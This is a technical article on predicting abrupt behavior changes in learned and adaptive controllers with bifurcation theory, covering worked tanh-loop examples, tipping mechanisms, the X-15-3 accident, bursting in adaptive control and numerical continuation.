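# Predicting abrupt behavior changes in learned controllers with nonlinear dynamics and bifurcation theory

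## How can a small change in conditions cause a sudden change in a controller's behavior?

A controller is a rule that reads the state of a machine and picks an action. For example, an autopilot reads an aircraft's tilt and moves a flap. In a learned controller, also called a policy, a training procedure sets the numbers in the rule, which is usually a neural network. Nonlinear dynamics is the branch of mathematics that studies how states evolve when effects are not proportional to causes. Bifurcation theory is the part of it that studies changes in the kind of behavior a system settles into.

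A learned controller can work well for months while conditions slowly change, such as when a bearing wears, a payload gains a few grams, or a sensor's delay grows by a millisecond. Then another small change, which looks no different from the earlier ones, may make the machine start to shake or leave its intended motion and not return.

### The closed loop as a map

To explain a sudden change in behavior, we have to consider the controller and the system it acts on together. They form a closed loop, in which each one's output is the other's input. If the controller acts at regular intervals, the closed loop is a map, which is a rule that takes the state at one step to the state at the next. A parameter is a quantity in that map, such as a mass, a delay or a gain, that stays fixed or drifts slowly while the state changes.

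An equilibrium is a state that the map sends to itself. Near an equilibrium, a small deviation is multiplied by roughly the same factor, called the multiplier, at each step. If the multiplier's magnitude is below 1, the deviation dies out. With several state variables there are several multipliers, and all of them must be below 1 in magnitude. An attractor is a state, cycle or bounded set of states to which nearby motions converge, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to it.

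A bifurcation is a change in the number, type or stability of attractors or other steady motions as a parameter crosses a critical value. Kuznetsov's standard textbook, *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory*, explains why these values are isolated in simple cases. A small change in a parameter moves an equilibrium slightly, but it can change the number, type or stability of nearby steady motions only if one of the equilibrium's multipliers reaches magnitude 1.

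A small change in conditions can cause a sudden change in behavior because its effect compounds over many steps. Multiplying a deviation by 0.99 or by 1.01 gives almost the same result after one step. After a thousand steps, 0.99 shrinks the deviation to about 0.00004 of its original size, while 1.01 would enlarge it about 20,000 times. The long-run behavior can therefore change abruptly even when the map changes smoothly with the parameter.

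### A loop that fails hard

One small example shows most of what can happen. The plant, which is the engineers' word for the machine under control, multiplies its state x by a at every step. With a above 1 it runs away if left alone. The controller subtracts k·tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to x for small x and levels off at 1 and −1. Many neural networks use tanh as their basic unit, so this is about the smallest neural controller one can write down. The leveling off, or saturation, means that the controller never pushes harder than k, much as a motor has a maximum torque. The closed loop is

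x → a·x − k·tanh(x).

Near zero, tanh(x) is nearly x, so the multiplier at zero is a − k. If k is fixed at 1.5 and a rises slowly, zero remains stable until a reaches 2.5.

The basin takes one more line of algebra. Each step multiplies x by the factor a − k·tanh(x)/x. The ratio tanh(x)/x is 1 at zero and falls toward 0 as x grows, so the factor climbs from a − k toward a. Wherever the factor lies between −1 and 1, the state moves closer to zero. Where it equals 1, the controller's push exactly cancels the plant's growth, and this happens at the x for which tanh(x)/x = (a − 1)/k. Beyond that point the state grows at every step. The basin of zero is therefore exactly the interval between this x and its mirror image. (Inside the interval the distance from zero falls at every step, which makes that distance a Lyapunov function, the kind of quantity on which stability proofs rest.)

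| a (with k = 1.5) | Multiplier at zero | Half-width of the basin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.3 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.98 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

As a rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the multiplier improves to 0, its best possible value, and small errors vanish almost at once, but the basin loses 60% of its width. An engineer who starts every test within 0.4 of zero will see the loop recover at every value of a up to 2.4. But at a = 2.4, the state never returns after a disturbance moves it to 0.5, although it would recover from the same disturbance at a = 2.0. Above a = 2.5, even the smallest deviation grows until something outside the model, such as a mechanical stop, limits it.

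This is a hard loss of stability, meaning that the system leaves for a distant behavior instead of a nearby one. The system may not recover when the change is reversed. If the state has already reached 10 when the engineer notices, returning a to 1.2 will not bring it back, because the basin of attraction at that value ends at 7.5.

Data from normal operation have the same limitation as gentle tests. Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, point out that stable systems provide little variation to learn from and that several models often fit the same data. In the tanh loop, measurements near zero reveal only a − k. Loops with a = 1.2, k = 0.7 and a = 2.4, k = 1.9 look alike there because both have multiplier 0.5, but the half-width of the basin is about 3.5 in the first and 1.07 in the second.

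### The same loop, failing softly

The controller's gain k can also be raised while a stays fixed at 1.2. The multiplier 1.2 − k is already negative, so the controller overcorrects and the state changes sign at each step while it shrinks. Once k exceeds 2.2, the multiplier is below −1 and the overcorrection no longer dies out. The state settles into a two-step oscillation between x and −x, where tanh(x)/x = (a + 1)/k. The amplitude is about 0.12 at k = 2.21 and about 0.37 at k = 2.3.

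This is a soft loss of stability, in which a small oscillation close to the old behavior replaces it. If the engineer turns k back below 2.2, the oscillation fades. A lasting oscillation can still wear out a gearbox, but it appears while there is time to react.

Saturation causes both outcomes. For small x, the loop maps x to approximately (a − k)·x + (k/3)·x³. When the multiplier a − k is 1, the cubic term has the same sign as the linear term and pushes the state outward, so the state cannot settle nearby. When the multiplier is −1, the two terms have opposite signs and the cubic term limits the growth. Whether a loss of stability is hard or soft therefore depends on nonlinear terms that the multiplier does not include.

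The gain experiment also shows that local stability and basin size can't be inferred from each other. As k rises from 1.5 to 2.2, the basin of zero widens from 7.5 to 11, because a stronger push can counteract larger deviations. The basin is therefore widest just before zero loses its local stability. *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) reports the same mismatch in a different class of systems, where the basin is large close to the point where local stability ends.

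Terms vary between fields. Neishtadt and Treschev (2021), in *Dynamical phenomena connected with stability loss of equilibria and periodic trajectories*, use "soft" and "hard". Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, classify bifurcations as safe, dangerous or explosive. Safe corresponds closely to soft, and dangerous to hard. In the rarer explosive type, the motion suddenly covers a much larger range but keeps returning close to the old attractor.

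### Other common bifurcations

Crawford (1991) classifies the bifurcations of maps by whether the multiplier that reaches magnitude 1 is 1, −1, or one of a pair of complex numbers.

At a = 2.5 the tanh loop has a multiplier of 1 and goes through a pitchfork bifurcation, in which two unstable mirror-image equilibria converge on the stable one between them. This requires perfect symmetry, and Sieber and Thompson (2011), in *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping*, note that a small asymmetry disrupts the pitchfork. If the loop receives a constant push of 0.01 per step, for example from a slightly miscalibrated sensor, the stable equilibrium meets only one of its unstable neighbors, at a ≈ 2.43 instead of 2.5, and both vanish.

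That event is a fold, also called a saddle-node bifurcation. Thompson and Sieber treat it as the typical dangerous case because the system must jump, and when the change is reversed, it does not return to its old state at the same parameter value. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

A Hopf bifurcation turns an equilibrium into an oscillation whose phase advances gradually. In a map, it requires a complex pair of multipliers, and therefore at least two state variables. The sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient determines whether the bifurcation is soft (supercritical) or hard (subcritical). *The Impact of Damping in Second-Order Dynamical Systems* (2020), a study with applications to power grids, reports a soft bifurcation in one model, where the coefficient is −0.0017, and a hard one in another, where it is positive.

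In the hard version, an unstable cycle surrounds the equilibrium and shrinks toward it as the critical value approaches. *Symmetry-breaking singular controller design for Bogdanov-Takens bifurcations* (2023) points out that the system returns to equilibrium only from states inside this small cycle, so a design that passes the linear stability test can still fail in use. *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (2026) includes a model that shows what the system jumps to. In this model, the size ρ of an oscillation changes at the rate −λρ + ρ³ − ρ⁵. When λ falls to 0, the quiet state loses stability and the system jumps to an oscillation of size 1. Setting the rate to zero shows that the large oscillation then persists until λ has risen to 1/4.

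Period doubling happens when a multiplier passes −1, after which the motion takes two rounds to repeat instead of one. The two-step oscillation in the tanh loop is a soft example. Sieber and Thompson list subcritical period doubling among the dangerous bifurcations.

Networks built from ReLU units can also undergo border-collision bifurcations, which smooth systems lack. A ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network is piecewise linear, with a boundary wherever a unit switches on or off. A border-collision bifurcation occurs when an equilibrium or cycle meets such a boundary and this changes the behavior. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) count up to 2^M linear pieces for a recurrent network with M units. Even with two units, they found parameter values at which a two-step cycle and a three-step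 cycle are both attractors, so the starting state alone determines which one appears.

Border collisions are hard to anticipate because the multiplier can skip the value 1. Monfared and Durstewitz (2019), in *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps*, analyze maps whose core is a single variable that follows one straight line left of zero and another right of it. For example, the slope could be 0.5 on the left and −3.5 on the right, with a constant μ added at each step. When μ is negative, the equilibrium is on the left and is stable, with a multiplier of 0.5. When μ is positive, the equilibrium is on the right, with a multiplier of −3.5, and their formulas give a stable three-step cycle through 0.93μ, −2.27μ and −0.13μ. In one-dimensional continuous maps, a three-step cycle also implies that chaotic motions exist. Because the multiplier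 stays at 0.5 right up to the change, the recovery from small disturbances gives no warning.

### Tipping by bifurcation, by noise and by speed

Tipping is any abrupt move to another attractor, and a bifurcation is only one possible cause. In *Tipping points in open systems*, a paper on climate models, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish three causes. A parameter can pass a bifurcation, noise can push the state out of its basin, or a parameter can change too fast for the state to follow its moving attractor. They show that each can cause tipping alone and that real systems can combine them.

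The tanh loop tips by bifurcation when a passes 2.5, but noise can tip it much earlier. Suppose random kicks with a standard deviation of 0.1 hit the loop at every step. At a = 2.0, deviations halve at each step, so the kicks hardly accumulate, and the edge of the basin is about eleven standard deviations of the resulting motion away from zero. At a = 2.4, deviations shrink by only a tenth per step, so the kicks accumulate more. The basin is also narrower, and its edge is now only about two standard deviations away. The loop will cross it before long, although zero is still stable. Sieber and Thompson describe this effect for the fold: if the parameter changes slowly enough, noise causes escape before the critical value, whereas a fast sweep can delay or suppress the early escape. They add that an escape caused by a strong enough jolt near a fold can look like pure bad luck, even though the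 escape was possible only because the fold was near.

Tipping caused by how fast conditions change is the least intuitive route. Kiers (2019), in *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, compares it to pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. The dishes move with the cloth if it is pulled slowly but stay behind if it is pulled fast, so the outcome depends on the speed of the pull rather than the distance.

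In the example, suppose the plant's balance point moves by r at each step while the controller always measures the deviation from the point's current position. If the balance point stopped anywhere, the loop would be as stable as before, with the same multiplier and basin, so changing the balance point's position causes no bifurcation. In coordinates that move with the balance point, however, steady motion acts as a constant push of size r. The controller can counter that push only up to the maximum of k·tanh(x) − (a − 1)·x. With k = 1.5, this limit is about 0.21 per step at a = 2.0 and about 0.017 at a = 2.4. If the balance point keeps moving faster than that, the state falls behind and never catches up.

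Ashwin and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how fast an equilibrium can move before the system fails to keep up. The system lags behind by roughly the equilibrium's speed divided by the rate of recovery, and it keeps up as long as this lag stays below a "tipping radius". Using the distance to the edge of the basin as the radius overestimates the critical speed, because recovery weakens away from the equilibrium. The estimate is four times too high in their fold example. In the tanh loop at a = 2.0, it is 0.64 per step, about three times the true limit.

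Results for continuous time may not hold for controllers that act in steps. Kiers shows that a continuous-time process and its step-by-step version, called a map, can differ in whether they tip, because the parameter stays fixed during each step of the map. A map can tip even when each position of the attractor lies inside the basins of all its later positions. There may also be more than one critical speed. According to *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026), when the boundary between basins is fractal, the speeds on the border between keeping up and tipping can form a fractal set, so a slightly faster change may be safe even though a slower one causes tipping.

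### Whether, at which value, and when

Someone responsible for a learned controller may want to predict three different things, and they call for different knowledge.

One question is whether an abrupt change can happen under the conditions the machine will meet. The multiplier is not enough to answer this because it describes only small deviations. In the tanh loop, we need the whole saturation curve to show that a basin edge exists, and we also need a way to rule out escape from a given set of starting states.

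Given an accurate model, one can calculate the parameter value at which the change happens by finding the equilibrium or cycle, following it as the parameter varies, and looking for a multiplier of magnitude 1 or a collision with a boundary. This value can be sensitive to details, as the shift from 2.5 to 2.43 under a push of 0.01 shows. Without a model, one has to rely on measurements, for instance of critical slowing down, which is the increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances as a multiplier approaches magnitude 1.

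The timing of the change is the hardest thing to predict. It depends on the parameter's path and speed and on the noise, which can trigger the change early, while drift can delay it. For the fold, Thompson and Sieber find that the chance of early escape depends on the ratio of drift speed to noise strength. With little noise, the change can come late instead. Kuznetsov warns that even a soft Hopf bifurcation looks sharp when the parameter drifts through it, because the state stays close to the equilibrium for a while after the equilibrium becomes unstable. Neishtadt and Treschev call this stability loss delay.

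The tanh loop does the same at its soft bifurcation. If k rises slowly from 2.0, with a = 1.2 and no noise, deviations shrink until k = 2.2 and don't return to their initial size until about k = 2.41. By then the stable oscillation has an amplitude of about 0.55. An engineer who watches only the state could see almost nothing at k = 2.2, then a sudden oscillation at some higher k. Steady noise would shorten the delay because it keeps adding deviations for the instability to amplify.

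## What did early adaptive controllers teach about sudden instability?

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, using the signals it measures. In the tanh loop, this would turn the gain k from a parameter into part of the state. Adaptive controllers were the first learned controllers put into service and the first studied with bifurcation theory. The X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, was using one when it broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, no other aerospace flight accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

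### How the MH-96 chose its gain

The aircraft's controller, Honeywell's MH-96, compared the aircraft's rotation with the rotation the pilot had commanded, multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. The gain must be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain makes the aircraft shake in dense air.

According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 found the right gain by raising it until the loop began to oscillate slightly, and a "gain changer" then kept that oscillation below a preset size. The design therefore deliberately held the loop close to a bifurcation, and it worked only as long as the loss of stability there was soft.

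Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes how the gain changer could set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contained the frequency it monitored, so they drove the gain too low. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillation, so the gain rose too high. The oscillation then grew until the actuators, which move the control surfaces, reached their maximum speed. NASA reports two earlier flights in which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll this way. In one, a modest pitch command combined with some roll was enough to cause this.

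### The last flight of the X-15-3

According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the X-15-3 left its carrier aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbed the electrical system.

The noise repeatedly pushed the gains down. This mattered at high altitude because the MH-96 also used the average gain to turn the small steering rockets on and off. These rockets replace the control surfaces where there is almost no air. The MH-96 turned them on at 90% of maximum gain and off at 60%. Thompson and Welsh found that the rockets were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and no instrument showed this to the pilot.

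Shortly after the peak, at about 260,000 feet, Adams was steering with the manual rocket controls when he apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft away from its path. It was flying sideways when it entered a spin at about 240,000 feet, which Adams reported by radio. The gain changer could not detect the small oscillation amid the large commands and fast rotation, so all gains rose to their maximum.

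At 10:34:30 the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive at about 120,000 feet. The pitch gain should have dropped as the air quickly thickened, but it stayed high. Seven seconds later the pitch loop went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The horizontal stabilizers swept back and forth through 20° at their maximum speed of 26° per second, so each cycle took about 1.5 seconds. The same surfaces controlled roll, so Adams lost effective control of both axes. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, 17 seconds after the limit cycle started.

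### Did adaptation cause the loss?

Thompson and Welsh named several causes but wrote that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical complications. This remained the common view for decades. In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* supported it with a simulation in which one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness partway through the climb. The simulated aircraft completed the flight with a modern adaptive controller, but with a reconstructed MH-96 it drifted in heading, left its planned path near the peak and fell into a spinning dive. Their 2010 paper on the accident, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, again proposed a replacement whose stability they could prove with a Lyapunov function.

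The simulation shows that the MH-96 could fail, but it is weak evidence about why this aircraft broke up. The 80% loss was an assumption meant to represent the electrical fault. An automatic loop replaced the pilot. The simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas the real one recovered before the fatal limit cycle began. The published description of the model gives a limit on how far the control surfaces can move but not on how fast. One simulated trajectory with one failure is far too little to support the claim by Dydek and colleagues that a modern controller would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely.

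In *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014), Orr, Statler and Barshi used reconstructed flight data and simulations of the control system to reach new conclusions about its behavior. In a 2017 reanalysis, they concluded that adaptation was not a causal factor. They blamed the structural filters, whose designers had not accounted for how the actuators behave at their speed limit.

### How a describing function predicts an oscillation

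The 2017 reanalysis relied on describing functions. This method assumes that the loop is already oscillating and that the command to the actuator is a sine wave of amplitude A. The engineer calculates the actuator's response and keeps only the part at the same frequency, assuming that the rest of the loop mostly filters out faster components. The describing function gives how much weaker and later this part is than the command. These two numbers depend on A for a saturating component but not for a linear one. An oscillation can sustain itself if a wave returns from one trip around the loop with the same size and timing. These two conditions determine the oscillation's amplitude and frequency.

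An actuator far beyond its speed limit R produces a triangle wave. If the angular frequency is ω, the wave rises from zero to its peak P in a quarter of a cycle, so

P = πR/(2ω).

The actuator reverses only when the returning command meets its current position, so it lags the command by arccos(P/A), where P is the actuator's peak deflection and A is the command's. The component of its motion at the command's frequency has amplitude 8P/π², or about 0.81P. For the X-15, the actuator's maximum rate R is 26° per second and P is 10°. If the command swings 20° to each side, the actuator lags by 60°, and its motion at the command's frequency has only 41% of the command's amplitude.

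To complete a simple loop, suppose that the rest of it consists of an integrator with gain K and a lag with time constant T, which stands for delays such as those of filters. Without a speed limit, this loop is stable at every positive K. With one, the two conditions become

P/A = ωT/√(1 + ω²T²) and 1 + ω²T² = 0.81·K·T.

The equations have no solution until K·T exceeds 1.23. With K = 10 per second and T = 0.2 seconds, they predict an oscillation with a period of 1.6 seconds and a command amplitude of about 17°. Smaller swings die out, while larger ones grow until something else limits them, such as the surfaces' end stops. The speed limit therefore gives the loop a basin edge, as saturation did in the tanh loop. The prediction is approximate. An almost exact solution for very large swings shows that they start to grow at K·T = 1, somewhat below the predicted 1.23.

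The product K·T also helps explain the dispute. In the X-15-3, the adaptation set the gain and the filters added much of the lag, so reducing either the gain or the lag could have prevented the oscillation. NASA's own account supports the criticism of the filters. Late in development, engineers added a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies, to keep the controller from shaking the tail structure. The filter's lag caused limit cycles, and they found an acceptable compromise only after lowering the whole range of gains.

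The reanalysis explains the oscillation better than the earlier simulation because it includes the speed limit that the control surfaces are known to have reached. The claim that adaptation played no part is harder to accept, because the gain changer failed to lower a gain that was too high for the dive. Barshi and the same two colleagues list the design of the adaptive gain control as a contributing factor.

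Researchers still study actuator rate limits. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, apply describing functions to actuators with limits on both speed and acceleration, a combination they call largely unexplored. Flight engineers also use numerical continuation to follow oscillations caused by such limits as a parameter changes.

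### Bursting in a simple gain-update loop

In the 1980s, theorists found that adaptation can destabilize a loop even without saturation. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analyze a loop small enough to work through by hand. The plant is

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + d,

where u is the control action and d is a small constant disturbance, such as a misaligned actuator. The controller does not know a or d. It applies u(t) = r − θ(t)·y(t), where r is the target, and updates its gain by

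θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ν·y(t)·(y(t+1) − r)/(1 + y(t)²).

The number ν sets the speed of adaptation. If d is zero and θ equals a, the output reaches the target in one step. While θ changes slowly, the multiplier of the output is m = a − θ.

If the target is zero, the disturbance d keeps the output slightly away from it, at y = d/(1 − m). Successive outputs then have the same sign, so each update raises θ a little and lowers m. The updates continue even though they cannot remove the error. m takes about 7/(3νd²) steps to fall from 0 to −1. With ν = 1, this is about 230 steps for d = 0.1 and about 23,000 for d = 0.01.

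Once m is below −1, the output starts to alternate in sign and grow. The alternating signs reverse the direction of the updates, which quickly bring m back up. For example, with d = 0.1, if the growth becomes noticeable when m is about −1.4, the output peaks near 0.5, about twelve times its quiet level. Within about ten steps, m returns to roughly −0.56 and the slow drift begins again.

Early adaptive controllers could run quietly for long periods and then produce violent transients, a behavior called bursting that Anderson described in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). A long record of good behavior gives little assurance that a controller will not burst, because a smaller disturbance only delays the burst. The controller learns from data that it has helped shape, as deployed models do when their owners retrain them. Kokotovic, Riedle and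 Praly (1985) describe slow drift in the controller's gains as a kind of instability that does not occur in loops with fixed gains.

### Hopf bifurcations and gains that never settle

With a nonzero target r, the loop has an equilibrium at y = r and m = −d/r. The output is on target only because the gain m has shifted to cancel the disturbance d. Linearizing the loop gives two multipliers whose product is −d/r. With r = 1 and ν = 1, the equilibrium is stable for d between −1 and 0.75. A multiplier reaches −1 at d = 0.75, which is a period-doubling bifurcation, and a complex pair reaches magnitude 1 at d = −1, which is a Hopf bifurcation. As d approaches either limit, the average output stays on target, but the loop recovers more and more slowly from disturbances.

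In 1983, Cyr, Riedle and Kokotovic reported a Hopf bifurcation in an adaptive system with unmodeled dynamics. Salam and Bai presented simulation evidence in 1986 that disturbances can generate bifurcations, and Golden and Ydstie (1988) used bifurcation analysis near equilibria and two-step cycles to explain bursts. España and Praly object that such local results describe too little of the whole motion, and they map the slow drift and the bursts across the full range of states.

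Unmodeled dynamics are parts of the plant that the controller's model leaves out. Their effect is clearest without any disturbance. Let the plant have one extra term, b·y(t−1), which the controller ignores, set the target to zero, and let each update correct the last error completely, so that θ rises by y(t+1)/y(t). The ratio ρ of each output to the one before it then obeys

ρ(t+1) = b/ρ(t) − b/ρ(t−1).

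If b is negative, the ratio can settle into a stable alternation between √(2|b|) and −√(2|b|). At b = −0.2, the output shrinks by 37% per step while the gain keeps switching between a + 0.32 and a − 0.32. Below b = −0.5, the output in this cycle grows. A fixed gain of θ = a would keep the output stable for any negative b above −1, so adaptation halves the margin here. If b is positive, the two-step cycle does not exist and the gain can vary irregularly, even while the output converges for small enough b. *Dynamics of Adaptive Control* (Mareels, 1986) includes Mareels's work with Bitmead on both kinds of behavior, which they called periodic and chaotic stabilization.

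### The remedies and their costs

One remedy is persistent excitation, keeping the signals varied enough for the controller to identify the plant, but this requires continually disturbing a machine that is supposed to run smoothly. The excitation must also be strong enough. In the loop above, a constant target of 1 is enough to identify the single unknown a, but a disturbance of 0.75 still destabilizes the equilibrium. Mareels adds that excitation may not help if the plant violates a standard condition of the stability proofs, which roughly requires that a certain part of the loop never lag by more than 90°. A small neglected delay can break this condition.

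Limits on adaptation avoid the probing. A dead zone, for example, stops the updates while the error is below a threshold. With a zero target, the drift stops before m reaches −1 if the threshold is larger than d/2. The designer has to accept a lasting error of up to the threshold and know in advance how large the disturbance can be, because the bursts return if the disturbance exceeds twice the threshold.

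Slower adaptation does not stop the drift. Halving the adaptation rate ν only doubles the time before instability appears, and it slows the controller's response to real changes in the plant. Faster adaptation creates high-frequency oscillations that can excite unmodeled dynamics, as Nguyen, Krishnakumar and Boskovic note in *An Optimal Control Modification to Model-Reference Adaptive Control for Fast Adaptation*.

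A designer can also cap the gains, as Dydek and colleagues do in their replacement for the MH-96. Their stability guarantee depends on a known cap, known limits on surface deflection, and baseline gains calculated at ten points along the planned flight. NASA had considered it an advantage of the MH-96 that its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the safer design gives up part of that advantage. Some drawback seems unavoidable, because *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) derives a lower bound on the worst-case performance of a wide class of estimation algorithms when excitation is insufficient.

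## Can one compute where a learned controller's behavior will change?

For the small loops above, a few lines of algebra give the critical parameter values. For an aircraft with a dozen state variables or a network with thousands of weights, algebra is not enough, and the values are computed by numerical continuation. This method follows an equilibrium or a cycle as a parameter changes and finds the bifurcations along the way. Engineers have applied it to aircraft since the early 1980s, mostly with hand-designed controllers. Work on learned controllers is newer, and there is much less of it.

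### Following an equilibrium

Take the tanh loop with k = 1.5 and a constant push of 0.01 per step. Its equilibria are the solutions of

(a − 1)·x − 1.5·tanh(x) + 0.01 = 0.

Continuation needs one solution to start from. If the equilibrium is stable, a simulation started nearby will settle on it. Blyth, Renson and Marucci (2020) analyze a neuron model in *Tutorial of numerical continuation and bifurcation theory for systems and synthetic biology*. Their simulation settles into an oscillation, so they locate the equilibrium inside the oscillation separately, as the state where every rate of change is zero. A simulation of the tanh loop at a = 2.0 does settle on an equilibrium, at x = 0.020.

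The program next predicts where the equilibrium will move as a rises. Differentiating the equation shows that the equilibrium moves at the rate x/(1 − m), where m is the equilibrium's multiplier. At a = 2.0 this rate is 0.04, so the predicted equilibrium at a = 2.2 is 0.028. The program then corrects the prediction with Newton's method, which replaces the equation with its tangent line and solves that. One round gives 0.0334, which is correct to four decimals. The program makes its next prediction from this corrected value.

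The division by 1 − m fails at a fold, where m reaches 1. Beyond a ≈ 2.43, there is no equilibrium near the old one for Newton's method to find. The standard remedy, pseudo-arclength continuation, treats both x and a as unknowns. It predicts the next point by moving a short distance along the tangent to the curve of equilibria, then corrects the prediction by searching at right angles to the tangent. The program can then go around the fold and follow the unstable equilibrium back toward smaller a. At a = 2.0, this equilibrium is at x = 1.27, which is the edge of the basin on that side. An ordinary simulation never settles there because the equilibrium is unstable.

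At every point the program also computes the multipliers and a few test functions, each of which changes sign at one type of bifurcation. The test function is m − 1 for a fold, m + 1 for period doubling, and the product of the complex pair minus 1 for a Hopf bifurcation. After a sign change, the program shortens its steps until it locates the crossing.

A new cycle may branch off there. After a period doubling, the program looks for states that repeat after two steps, but the old equilibrium also satisfies that condition, and Newton's method tends to converge to it. One way to avoid this is to fix a small amplitude for the cycle and solve for the parameter. In the tanh loop without the push, with a = 1.2, an amplitude of 0.1 gives k = 2.207. The program can then follow the cycle as it followed the equilibrium.

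Continuation is more efficient than simulating a grid of parameter values, according to Blyth and colleagues, but it still needs an attentive user. In their example, two families of cycles disappear when they collide with an unstable equilibrium. The software stops converging without reporting a bifurcation, and the user has to work out why.

### An airliner near stall

NASA's Generic Transport Model is a scaled, remotely piloted twin-engine airliner with a matching simulation, built to study loss of control. *Nonlinear Dynamics of Aircraft Controller Characteristics Outside the Standard Flight Envelope* (Gill, Lowenberg and colleagues, 2015) applied continuation to the simulated aircraft together with its controller. The controller's design was based on a linear model at one flight condition, with an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) of 4.28°. The study varied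 the pilot's commanded angle of attack from 0° to 30°.

Steady flight goes through a Hopf bifurcation at a command of 12°, where the wings begin to stall. A small oscillation replaces it and disappears at 12.7°. Descending turns are also attractors of this closed loop. At higher commands they develop large oscillations, which begin at 20.3° on one side and 21° on the other and grow until the control surfaces reach their end stops. Gill and colleagues regard these large oscillations as potential losses of control. A second controller, which blends gains designed at 4.28°, 13° and 22°, removes all of these oscillations.

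The gains can serve as the parameter. The study multiplied all of them by a common factor, where 0 means no control and 1 means the design values, at a command of 20°. With the first controller, one of the descending turns loses stability when the factor is just above 1, so the design has almost no margin there, though its behavior at 1 would not show this. With the second controller, the turns stay stable from about 0.15 to at least 2.

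Without a controller, the aircraft also has steep spins as attractors. The study raised only the gains that respond directly to the aircraft's motion, and the spins vanished when those gains reached 35% of their design values, mainly because of the rudder's response to yaw. Gains above 35% are not necessarily safe, because a large stable oscillation exists alongside other attractors at some gains below 68%. A weakened controller could therefore remove the spins but leave the aircraft oscillating.

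All of these values describe a model. In a longer version of the study, *A nonlinear stability analysis of aircraft controller characteristics*, Gill, Lowenberg and colleagues (2014) report that the simulation reproduces the real test aircraft's loss of altitude and uncommanded roll in a stall. This match supports the model near 12° more than it supports the predictions above 20°. The full simulation has 278 state variables, but the continuation runs used eight for the aircraft's motion. Neglected delays could also shift the critical values.

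### Where linear designs stop being valid

A linear design can also fail when the branch in use has no bifurcation. Gill and colleagues recount an earlier study of a simplified fighter whose controller met its handling targets in normal flight but had an isola, a closed loop of solutions disconnected from the intended branch. Linear analysis of the design looked equally good at every angle of attack from 0° to 60°, yet the aircraft could settle at 32° after a command of 50°. The isola exists only for commands between 49.7° and 51.2°, but it distorts large maneuvers over a much wider range.

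Continuation can measure such distortions. The engineer adds a sine wave to the command and follows the response as the frequency changes, first with a small wave and then with larger ones. Where the responses to small and large waves differ, the linear design no longer describes the aircraft. On the same fighter model, a speed limit of 45° per second on the elevator creates a second isola, this time an oscillation, for commands between 34° and 46.4°. A step from 25° to 37° is enough to put the aircraft into this oscillation. The X-15 had the same problem, and simulation from a few gentle starts would miss it.

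The closest case to a controller that learns in operation is also from flight control. An extremum-seeking controller oscillates its output, measures whether the quantity it is meant to minimize rises or falls, and moves toward the minimum without a model of the plant. Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2022), in *Performance Assessment of an Extremum Seeking Controller Using Continuation Methods*, analyzed one that adjusts the tailplane of a simulated NASA airliner until the elevator is no longer needed for level trim. They added two variables that generate the oscillation, so that continuation software could handle the whole loop. With an oscillation of 6 radians per second the controller found the right setting, but at 4 it settled on a wrong one. Continuation showed three stable responses at every frequency above 2.56. They had deliberately tuned the controller badly and extrapolated the aerodynamic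 data so that wrong settings would exist, so the example demonstrates the method, not a defect in a real aircraft.

### Networks made of linear pieces

ReLU networks require a different calculation. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and a recurrent network follows the rule z → W·z + h. We find the equilibrium by solving one linear equation, which gives z = (I − W)⁻¹·h, where I is the identity matrix. This solution is an equilibrium of the network only if it lies in the region of state space where this W applies. Otherwise it is called "virtual".

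A border-collision bifurcation can occur when the equilibrium reaches the edge of its piece, because a different W applies beyond that edge. A continuation program for such a network must therefore track the input to every unit as well as the multipliers.

For the one-variable map with slope a to the left of zero, slope d to the right and a positive constant, Monfared and Durstewitz give formulas for what appears after the collision. A cycle with one point on the right and n − 1 points on the left exists if a is positive and

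d < −(1 − aⁿ⁻¹)/((1 − a)·aⁿ⁻²).

An n-step cycle has multiplier aⁿ⁻¹·d. For a = 0.5, this gives a stable three-step cycle when d is between −4 and −3, and a stable four-step cycle when d is between −8 and −7. The formulas apply to larger networks only if the variable they describe receives no feedback from the other variables, and few trained networks meet this condition.

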